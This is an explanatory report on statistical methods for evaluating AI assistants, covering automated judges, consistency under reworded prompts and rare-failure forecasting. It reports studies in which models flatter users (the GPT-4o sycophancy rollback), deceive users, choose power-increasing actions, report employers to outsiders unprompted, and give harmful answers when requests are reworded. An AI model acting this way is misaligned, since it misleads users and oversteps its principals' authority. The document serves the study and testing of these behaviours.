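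*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), a more recent study, reached a similar conclusion about coverage. It examined how well a few people's labels predict how a larger panel will label the same item, using conversations labelled for emotion. In one collection of conversations, the first extra label reduced the prediction error (log loss) by 0.58 and the second by 0.22. In all 15 budget settings tested, spreading a fixed budget over more items did better than concentrating it on fewer, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

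Using more judges per response is still worthwhile when disagreement among them matters. If seven of ten people accept an answer about a religious custom and three find it insulting, a developer who asks only one of them will probably miss the problem. But this disagreement does not show that the assistant is inconsistent, because all ten people read the same answer.

The number of different judges matters, as well as the number of votes. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) revisited the toxicity data, in which the same people had labelled 20 comments at a time. A strict rater tends to be strict about all 20, so their labels are not independent. Accounting for this doubled the number of ratings needed for a significant result on some measures and raised it from 500 to 2,500 on others, including accuracy.

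The same thing can happen with preference votes. Suppose ten judges each assess 30 of 300 comparisons, and any two votes by the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because some judges always like long answers. By the formula for groups of similar prompts, the 300 votes are worth only

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 122

independent votes. Pandita and colleagues recommend having more people label each item. But even in their new analysis, the cheapest design for accuracy on the toxicity data used one rating per comment, so recruiting more people and giving each of them fewer comparisons may be the better remedy for a preference evaluation.

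### What automated judges change

Automated judges make large tests affordable. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $600 to have GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 46,500 pairs of responses, or about 1.3 cents a pair. At that price, collecting the 6,570 untied votes needed to detect a margin of 0.02 would have cost about $160, even though the judge called 47% of pairs equal. Hosking and colleagues paid people more than twenty times as much per pair.

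The cheap judge was also about as good as a person at predicting other people's choices. It agreed with the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth person. Language models often favour a response because of its position, so the price included running every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The researchers recorded a tie if the order changed the verdict.

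An automated judge can agree with people and still be inaccurate, since it can share their weaknesses and add its own. Collecting more verdicts does not remove a bias that affects all of them. A language model that judges every comparison is effectively a single rater with one set of preferences. If it favours an assistant's style by five percentage points, the result of 100,000 comparisons will be very precise but still off by those five points.

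Li and colleagues showed how easily style can change such a judge's verdicts. They instructed GPT-4-Turbo to write responses with the three properties that GPT-3.5-Turbo most preferred for each kind of prompt. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the win rate of these responses against GPT-4-Turbo's ordinary ones rose from 50% to 82%. When the researchers instead targeted the preferences of GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger judge, and used it to judge the responses, the win rate rose by less than one point. They also tried properties that people liked, with two of the researchers judging responses to 80 prompts, and the win rate stayed at 50%.

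A stronger model is not necessarily a fairer judge of its own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models for self-preference, the tendency to favour one's own responses. A judge might prefer its own response because that response is better, so the researchers paired responses of equal quality and counted any preference between them as bias. More capable models were no less biased, and on some measures they were more biased. Scoring several aspects of each response separately reduced the bias by about 31.5% on average.

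The finding depends on whether the pairs really were equally good, which the researchers established without human labels. Tech Times does offer a plausible explanation, that a language model tends to favour text to which it assigns high probability, including its own. Similarly, if a developer trains an assistant on one model's responses and then uses a related model as the judge, the assistant may gain votes for the style it copied.

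An automated judge that reads one prompt at a time can't detect contradictions between answers to different prompts any better than a person can. A developer could show the judge answers to two prompts together and ask whether they conflict, but that would be a different test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows how these weaknesses can combine. It included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memories of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive eagerness to please the user).

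Before the launch, the company had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it covered | What it indicated |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared tests ("offline evaluations") | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model before launch | Some testers thought it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No result reported for this update |
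| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

None of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company's published guidelines explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the launch process. The expert testers did not identify sycophancy either. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

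OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It launched the update because the users who tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

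The company's A/B test counted approval, and a larger sample would not have corrected that. Suppose users prefer a flattering model in 55% of comparisons. The developer might miss that preference with 300 votes but would almost certainly detect it with several thousand, and would then launch the worse model with more confidence. The problem became obvious within days of the full release. A larger trial would have included more kinds of conversation, so someone reading the responses might have recognized it sooner.

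The A/B test was also too similar to the training, because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, such a test will score the resulting flattery as an improvement. A useful check needed a different standard, such as whether the assistant challenged a reckless plan even if the user would have preferred encouragement.

Some sycophancy is also hard to recognize in a single conversation. If two people describe the same quarrel from opposite sides and the assistant tells each that they are right, both may give it a thumbs-up. Each answer can look like ordinary sympathy to someone who reads only one of the conversations.

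All of this comes from the company's own account, published a week after the rollout finished. It gives no scores for the prepared tests and no win rate for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strong the favourable evidence was or how many testers had doubts. But the account is unflattering to the company, which admits overruling a warning that turned out to be right.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with reliability, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. The company did not specify how poor a sycophancy test result would have to be to block a launch.

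## Measuring inconsistency with repeated and reworded prompts

A developer can look for inconsistency directly by sending an assistant the same prompt many times, or several wordings of it, and comparing the responses. The developer doesn't need a rival assistant for either test, but does need a reliable way to decide whether a response is acceptable or whether two responses agree.

### Sending the same prompt many times

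In a repeated-sampling test, the evaluator starts a new conversation for each attempt, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and uses the sampling settings that users will have. A person, a program or an automated judge then marks every response against the same requirements. If c of n responses to a prompt pass, c/n estimates the success rate for that prompt.

That estimate is useful only if the rate is a stable property of the prompt. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports this for one small model, Qwen3-8B, using 50 responses to each question in six benchmarks. Two groups of 20 responses to the same question had a more similar mix of correct, incorrect and invalid answers than two groups of responses to different questions.

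Let s(x) be the success rate on prompt x. Independent attempts all succeed with probability s(x)^k, so the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over the prompts, is

E[s(x)^k].

Assistant C has a 90% success rate on every prompt, while Assistant D always fails on a tenth of prompts and always succeeds on the rest. Both fail about 10% of the time overall, so telling them apart requires repeated attempts at each prompt.

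| Attempts per prompt | C succeeds every time | D succeeds every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |
| 16 | 19% | 90% |

It is tempting to estimate this by raising c/n to the power k, but the result is too high. Suppose nine of ten responses pass. The shortcut gives 0.9^8, or 43%. But if we pick eight of those ten responses at random, all eight pass only when the one failure is among the two left out, which happens 20% of the time. In general, the correct estimate for one prompt is

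(c choose k) / (n choose k),

the share of possible groups of k responses in which every response passes. For a prompt with a true success rate of 90% and ten responses, this gives 43% on average, while the shortcut gives 55%.

### Which of two 90% assistants is safer

D looks twice as reliable as C over eight attempts but equally reliable on average, and a developer can't tell from either number which is safer to use.

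Suppose the tenth of prompts that D answers badly are questions about medicine doses for children. A parent who asks again gets a second bad answer, which may seem to confirm the first. A parent who asks C twice has an 18% chance of getting one good answer and one bad one, and the disagreement is a warning. The developer could also have C write five answers and return the one that most of them support. If the answers are easy to compare, this raises C's success rate to 99%, but it would not help D.

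But a company that sends one fixed prompt thousands of times a day would prefer D, provided it first checks that D handles that prompt. D's developer might also be able to recognise the tenth of prompts that D handles badly and send those users elsewhere. The difference between the assistants matters mainly to people who repeat a prompt, because someone who sends eight different prompts, drawn at random, has a 43% chance of eight good responses from either one. Neither number measures how serious the failures are, which matters to everyone.

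Some current models differ much as C and D do. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtectionBench, a set of 285 prompts in which an ordinary event affects an object and a person or animal. In one, a girl at little risk is playing in ankle-deep water that is ruining a camera, and the model must say which to deal with first. The researchers ran each prompt four times, with the models' reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level.

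| Model | Responses that put the person or animal first | Prompts where at least one of four responses did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 35% |
| dots3-note-prev | 32% | 74% |

If a model had the same 32% chance of making this choice on every prompt, the choice would appear in at least one of four responses on 79% of prompts. The second model comes close to that figure, but GPT-5.6 Sol makes nearly all such choices on the same third of the prompts. Li and colleagues do not call the choice an error, although none of their four human raters made it.

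Consistency and average behaviour can also move in opposite directions. With a little reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol put the person or animal first in only 6% of responses, but the share of prompts on which its four choices differed rose from 8% to 13%.

### The worst score in several attempts

Many tasks have graded scores rather than a pass or a fail. For these, an evaluator can calculate the score a user should expect from the worst of k responses. If the n scores for one prompt, from lowest to highest, are y₁ to yₙ, the worst-of-k score is

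Σ yᵢ × (n − i choose k − 1) / (n choose k).

The worst-of-k score is an average in which each score is weighted by how often it would be the lowest in a random group of k. For instance, if nine of ten responses score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.82. The worst-of-five score is 0.5, because the bad response appears in half of all groups of five, and the worst-of-ten score is 0.1. When every score is 0 or 1, the worst-of-k score is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

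OpenAI has reported worst-of-k results for HealthBench, its collection of health conversations with written grading criteria. A response's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available. For current models, *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reports average scores on 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 all score between 0.62 and 0.63, with overlapping margins of error. A model could get the same average whether its responses to each conversation were all middling or ranged from excellent to harmful.

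*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) compares the score for a single response with the score for the worst of ten responses to each of 60 clinical cases. The worst-of-ten score was about two thirds lower for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and about a third lower for MedGPT, a specialised medical model. Claude 3.7's worst-of-ten score was below 0.1. A developer who saw only the averages would have had no reason to expect drops this large. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the figures are poor evidence about today's assistants.

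### Comparing answers to different wordings

*CheckList* (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020), a method for testing language software, included an early form of the rewording test. Its invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the output and check that it stays the same.

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite each question with a different structure or tone, and discarded versions that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information as the original, and used a smaller model to check that each implied the other. Finally, they compared each tested model's answer to the original wording with the majority answer across all the wordings.

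Let A be the accuracy on the original wording. Let a be the share of all questions that go from right on the original to wrong by majority, and b the share that go the other way. If every answer is simply right or wrong, then

mismatch rate = a + b,

change in accuracy = b − a,

flip rate = a / A.

The flip rate is therefore the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after rewording. GPT-4o, for example, got 79.2% of one set of mathematics problems right by either method, but its mismatch rate was 9.7%. If every mismatch was a change between right and wrong, rewording turned 4.9% of all answers from right to wrong and the same share from wrong to right. The flip rate would then be about 6%.

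The two smallest Qwen3 models had the highest mismatch rates in the study, at just over 23%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering had lower rates, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the problem. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 3.1% on school mathematics but 13.9% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, even though its accuracy on SimpleQA changed by only 0.1 points.

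Some of these mismatches are changes between a wrong answer and no answer, rather than the loss of a correct one. Responses to factual questions could be labelled "not attempted" as well as correct or incorrect. Qwen3-1.7B had a 22% mismatch rate on SimpleQA but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so nearly all its changes must have been between answering wrongly and declining to answer. A user would still care about that difference, but it needs a different fix.

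Because it relies on a majority, the mismatch rate also misses a model that gives an odd answer to one or two wordings. GPT-4.1 gave at least two different labels on 15% of the school mathematics questions, five times its mismatch rate. But this count rises with the number of wordings. If each wording has an independent 5% chance of a wrong answer, the share of questions with mixed results is 14% with three wordings and 37% with nine. Evaluators who want to compare tests of different sizes can use the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get different labels. Faghih and colleagues calculate it for each question as

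1 − Σ Pₗ²,

where Pₗ is the share of wordings that receive label l.

Models that failed a question as originally worded often answered at least one rewording correctly. The researchers interpret this as knowledge that the models have but don't reliably use. To try to recover it, they had models reword each SimpleQA question before answering. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but in five of those six the share of wrong answers rose even more. GPT-3.5 went from 9% right and 40% wrong to 12% right and 68% wrong, mostly because it stopped declining to answer.

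*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* covered 34 models and nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each with five rewordings. Between 15% and 30% of the questions drew more than one answer, though under 6% on every test drew three or more. Most models also scored lower on the reworded questions than on the originals. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did worse, five did about the same and one improved.

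The same study shows why consistency should be interpreted alongside accuracy. Among larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent, but the opposite was true of smaller models. The researchers could not fully explain this, but their results suggest a likely reason. Four of the weakest models have identical scores on all six tests, as they would if each chose the same option number every time. A model that did this would be perfectly consistent even though its answers were useless.

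### Flips that come from the test itself

Rewording a question can change its meaning without anyone noticing. "How long does cooked rice keep?" and "How long is cooked rice at its best?" look alike, but the first is about safety and the second is about taste, so different answers may both be right.

Faghih and colleagues checked for this risk by having five people review about 1,250 pairs of wordings. The reviewers agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the test. If the other 8% of rewordings on school mathematics had all changed the question, nearly half of all sets of eight would contain at least one faulty version. A single faulty version can make an assistant fail a measure that requires a right answer to every wording, although a majority vote can still come out right.

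The researchers also repeated the analysis using only rewordings that GPT-5 also approved, and concluded that their findings held. They did for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, whose mismatch rate stayed near 13%. But GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. The stricter sets contained slightly fewer rewordings, which may explain a little of the drop, but faulty rewordings may have caused a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency in these stronger models.

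The multiple-choice study has weaker evidence that its rewordings kept the original meaning. Its researchers found that models gave more distinct answers as the number of wordings grew, and they treat the orderly increase as a sign of good rewordings. But adding a wording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and rewordings that changed the question would produce the same pattern. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragments. One of the six tests asks how an unfinished passage continues, so completing the passage could change the correct answer. The researchers call for further validation.

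Graders cause false flips too. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, two automated judges labelled the same responses as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and gave the same label only 51.6% of the time. They still ranked the models in nearly the same order, because many small disagreements average out over a whole test. They don't average out in a flip rate, which depends on the labels of individual responses. The judges agreed more often on concrete questions, such as whether a response had followed its instructions (86%), so grading narrow requirements should produce fewer false flips than giving a general verdict.

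Even a fairly good grader can make a steady assistant look erratic. If a grader mislabels 5% of responses at random, two equally good answers will receive different labels

2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

of the time. Repeated attempts magnify the problem. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of good responses, a perfect assistant will appear to succeed in all eight attempts on only 85% of prompts. Worst-of-k scores suffer in the same way, because the lowest of ten marks is often the harshest piece of grading. Evaluators can measure this by having a second grader mark some of the same responses. Faghih and colleagues used four automated judges and accepted a label only when at least three agreed.

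Random sampling can also be mistaken for an effect of wording. If an assistant has a 90% success rate on every wording of a question, one response to each of two wordings will differ in success 18% of the time. Faghih and colleagues avoided this by turning off sampling randomness. To test the assistant as people use it, an evaluator should sample each wording several times and check whether responses to different wordings disagree more often than responses to the same one.

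### Evidence that rewording matters little

Some results suggest that developers needn't worry much about wording. In the multiple-choice study, models ranked in almost the same order by score on the reworded questions as on the originals (the rank correlation was above 0.9 on every test). Someone who only wants to know which model is more accurate can therefore skip the rewording.

More recently, ProtectionBench tested whether rewording its 285 prompts changed the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded each prompt once, and two other models rejected 23 of the new versions, leaving 262. Li and colleagues sampled four responses to each of these from each of four models. They compared the original and reworded prompts on how often each model put the person or animal first, and on the share of prompts where it did so at least once in four attempts. For both measures, the 95% interval for the change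 included zero in all four models. They conclude that their results are robust to the rewordings they tested, but they do not conclude that wording never matters.

This is good evidence that the benchmark's averages do not depend on one particular phrasing, but much weaker evidence that the models are consistent. The check compares averages, so changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out, as they did for GPT-4o. The intervals are also wide. DeepSeek V4 Pro made the choice at least once on 37% of the original prompts and 31% of the reworded ones, and the interval for that change runs from a 12-point fall to a 1-point rise. The rewordings also had to keep the two possible actions in their original order, which real users would not do.

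The order in which a prompt names two options can strongly affect the answer, at least for smaller models. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, naming the rivers in both orders. Order influenced the answers more than any other superficial feature they measured. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.

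Machine-written rewordings probably also understate the variety of real prompts. The rewordings are fluent and complete, while real users make spelling mistakes, leave things out and write in their second language. Faghih and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds, and warn that people who phrase things unusually may get worse service.

### Long answers, follow-up messages and related questions

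Most rewording tests use questions with short, checkable answers. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested whether models express the same values in short and long answers. In the short version, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to disclose an illness. In the long version, it listed 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with the most important. The researchers used the choices and the order of the arguments to estimate how strongly each model favoured 301 values, such as honesty and privacy.

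The two sets of estimates were only weakly correlated, and post-training modestly improved the match. Part of the mismatch could come from the method, since choosing an action and ordering arguments are different tasks. But the estimates also differed between five-argument and ten-argument answers, which used the same method. When the same question was asked ten times, the long answers agreed with one another less on public controversies than on everyday dilemmas. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent.

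Assistants can also change their answers within a conversation. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and then replied "Think again" nine times without adding any information. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to 30.1%. When the researchers repeated the question instead, its accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 percentage points, so the cause seems to be the implied doubt rather than the length of the conversation. GPT-4o, a stronger model, lost less accuracy, though both models are now old.

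He and colleagues describe the process with two probabilities. If a right answer turns wrong with probability p at each turn, and a wrong answer turns right with probability r, accuracy eventually settles at

r / (p + r).

Suppose that each time a user expresses doubt, an assistant abandons 5% of its right answers and corrects 10% of its wrong ones. With repeated doubt, its accuracy will drift towards 67%, even if it starts at 90%. An assistant should sometimes change its mind, so a low rate of abandoning right answers matters more than a low rate of change overall.

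Evaluators can also ask different questions whose answers should be consistent with each other. Lehmann and colleagues asked models how long each river was and which was longer. The direct comparisons often contradicted the lengths the models gave, and the lengths were more often right. The models contradicted themselves less often when asked to reason step by step. This kind of test needs no answer key, because a model that says one river is 2,800 kilometres long and another is 1,200, then calls the second one longer, must have got at least one answer wrong.

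### Tasks in which answers should vary

Evaluators can measure consistency by checking whether each response meets the requirements instead of comparing the responses' texts. Any measure of text similarity would give a perfect score to an assistant that told a child the same bedtime story ten nights in a row. Bedtime stories for a four-year-old can have very different plots, but none should be frightening. If one in ten is, the assistant has a per-prompt success rate of 90%, and a parent who asks for eight stories has a 57% chance of getting at least one frightening story.

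Rewording a prompt can also justify a different answer when the task is open-ended. Faghih and colleagues included formal, casual and supportive tones among their rewordings, and this is harmless when the answer is a number. But someone who asks casually how to word a resignation letter may want a shorter, friendlier reply than someone who asks formally. An evaluator would have to ignore length and tone and check only what both users need, such as a clear leaving date.

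## Estimating and searching for rare failures beyond the test set

An assistant may respond well to a prompt in a test and still have a small chance of responding badly to the same prompt later. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a developer who samples even a hundred responses will almost certainly record a pass. With more samples or a more efficient method, the developer can estimate the chance and learn about failures that never appeared in the test.

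Such prompts are common, at least among requests a model should refuse. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests from a public safety test, with no attempt to trick the models. They first generated one response per request by choosing the most probable token at each step, then sampled 10,000 responses per request.

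| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which responses were harmful, and with this many responses even a tiny error rate matters. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would flag at least one response on 63% of requests. This judge was probably more accurate, because errors on one refusal in 50,000, spread evenly, would account for Olmo's entire 18%. Still, some requests in the last column may be counted only because the judge wrongly flagged a refusal.

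The extra samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 at first responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5, but after 1,000 samples per request it had responded harmfully to more.

### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger set

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to forecast what will happen on many more prompts than the developer has tested. For a given kind of bad response, let p be the probability that a response to a particular prompt is of that kind. The developer estimates p for every test prompt and converts it to a score,

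ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and the two logarithms put extremely small probabilities on a manageable scale.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores belong to the Gumbel family, which implies a straight line for high scores:

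log S = aψ + b,

where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

The worst of n prompts should have a score that about 1/n of all prompts exceed. Setting S = 1/n and converting back to a probability gives

ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the highest probability of a bad response is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. The method fits a line to all ten of the highest points, but this example uses only these two. The highest has S = 1/1,000 and the tenth highest has S = 1/100, so a is about −5.68 and b is about −19.5.

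| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Chance that a response to it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

If the developer had sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts, there would have been a more than 99.8% chance that every response passed. Yet the forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that fails about once in 60 attempts.

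The other prompts add to the risk. If the assistant responds once to each of 100,000 prompts on the line above, the chance of at least one bad response is about 12%, although the worst prompt alone contributes less than 2%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the combined risk could be high even when no single prompt was very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Extreme value theory doesn't determine which of the three families applies, and the researchers expect Gumbel partly by analogy with how a model's errors shrink with more training. The forecasts are therefore the main evidence for the method.

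In their largest experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. Sampling enough responses to measure such small probabilities would have been impractical, so they chose one harmful sentence for each topic and calculated its probability by multiplying the probabilities that the tested model gave to each token in the sentence. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against up to 90,000 others.

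For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
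| Chance of at least one bad response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Its forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance.

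The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. The method also predicted 75% of the cases in which a prompt in the larger set failed more than half the time but no test prompt did.

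Jones and colleagues also tested prompts that were not attacks. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and measured how often a model given each one would make a bad choice, such as an action that increased its own power. When they forecast how many system prompts would lead the model to make the bad choice, the average error was 1.05 for the line and 4.10 for the bell curve. This setup is closer to how a developer adapts one model to many uses, although the questions were multiple-choice and models may behave differently in open conversation.

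### Where extrapolation stops being safe

These experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to the 2.6 billion messages that ChatGPT received each day in mid-2025 means multiplying by more than a million. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

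Small errors in the test also grow as the forecast extends to more prompts. If the highest probability in the example had been 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, with the tenth highest unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60. Fitting ten points reduces this problem, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test.

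These forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same population. Attackers adapt their prompts to each model, and ordinary users find new uses for an assistant once it can do more. A forecast from last year's prompts doesn't account for either change.

Even if usage doesn't change, the method can miss a failure confined to one rare kind of prompt. Suppose an assistant always gives the wrong dose for one uncommon drug, and users ask about that drug once in 50,000 messages. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such question. The ten highest probabilities in the test would then come from other, milder problems, and the line through them would carry no information about the drug. Extrapolation works best when risk rises gradually from one prompt to the next, so that the worst prompts in the test resemble the even worse ones outside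 it.

### Estimating small probabilities with fewer samples

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an established method for estimating rare events, to measure each prompt with fewer responses. They make an altered copy of the model that gives bad responses more often, sample responses from the copy, and then correct the estimate for the alteration. To make the copy, they shift the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with bad responses.

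Let P(y) be the probability that the original model writes response y, and Q(y) the probability that the altered copy does. From k responses written by the copy, the estimated probability of a harmful response is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) P(yᵢ)/Q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model responds harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the altered copy does so 20% of the time. In 500 responses from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful response, and the estimate is

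100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1/10,000.

By contrast, 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

In practice, the ratios vary from one response to the next, and a few very large ones can dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore keep the copy close to the original, for example by using it to generate only the opening of a response and using the original for the rest. On the harmful requests, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

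The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, with the largest savings where these were rarest. But the researchers tested only 20 questions for each fault, and they chose leading ones, such as a request for details about an animal that doesn't exist, because ordinary prompts would have produced too few failures to check the estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through the internet can't use it. It can't correct the judge's mistakes either, and these distort the estimate more when real failures are rarer.

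### How rewording changes a small probability

Because their estimates took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study the effects of rewording in more detail than a pass-or-fail test allows. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, for 7,725 prompts in total. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from practically zero to about 1 in 670.

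For each of 100 requests, the researchers then sampled 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the most dangerous rewording. With Llama 3.1, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful response, compared with 61% of the rewordings. Because these were new samples, chance errors in choosing the worst of 25 can't explain the difference. However, some rewordings softened the request, so part of the difference may come from asking for something slightly different. In one published example, the user originally says the aim is to trick a business, and the rewording leaves this out.

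To see whether some prompts could predict the risk on others, the researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 prompts in a test set and treated the remaining 70% as later use. Let F(t) be the share of test prompts whose probability of a harmful response is at most t. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is then

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The predictions were close to what happened in the other 70%. But this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The later set was only a little over twice as large as the test set, and the formula can't predict anything worse than the worst test prompt, because F is 1 beyond that point. With 25 versions of each request split at random, nearly every request would have had some versions in both sets. The experiment therefore supports predictions about new wordings of requests already in the test set, but gives little evidence about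 new requests.

### Searching for failures with an auditor model

A developer who suspects a particular failure can look for it directly. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, such as a user with paranoid beliefs about a doctor. An auditor model then plays the user in a conversation with the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can also write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, and roll the conversation back to try another approach. A judge model scores the transcripts. The researcher then reads the most worrying ones and revises the descriptions.

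The company's study of whistleblowing shows why this last step is useful. The auditor placed models in invented organisations as autonomous agents, with evidence of wrongdoing buried among routine documents. Some models tried to report their employers to outsiders. After reading the transcripts, the researchers varied the scenarios and found that models did this more often when they had more freedom to act and when the organisation's leaders were involved. Models sometimes did it even over activities that the documents stated were harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea, a case that few people writing test prompts would have thought to include.

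Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates, most often in extreme scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best on most measures. Claude's result deserves some caution because Anthropic built both the model and the test, although five models from three companies took turns as auditor and judge. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that its results will be seen as neutral.

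*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool to Petri that examines one behaviour in depth rather than looking broadly for problems. Given a written definition of the behaviour, models work out what to look for, invent scenarios and play them out with the assistant. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly it shows the behaviour. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

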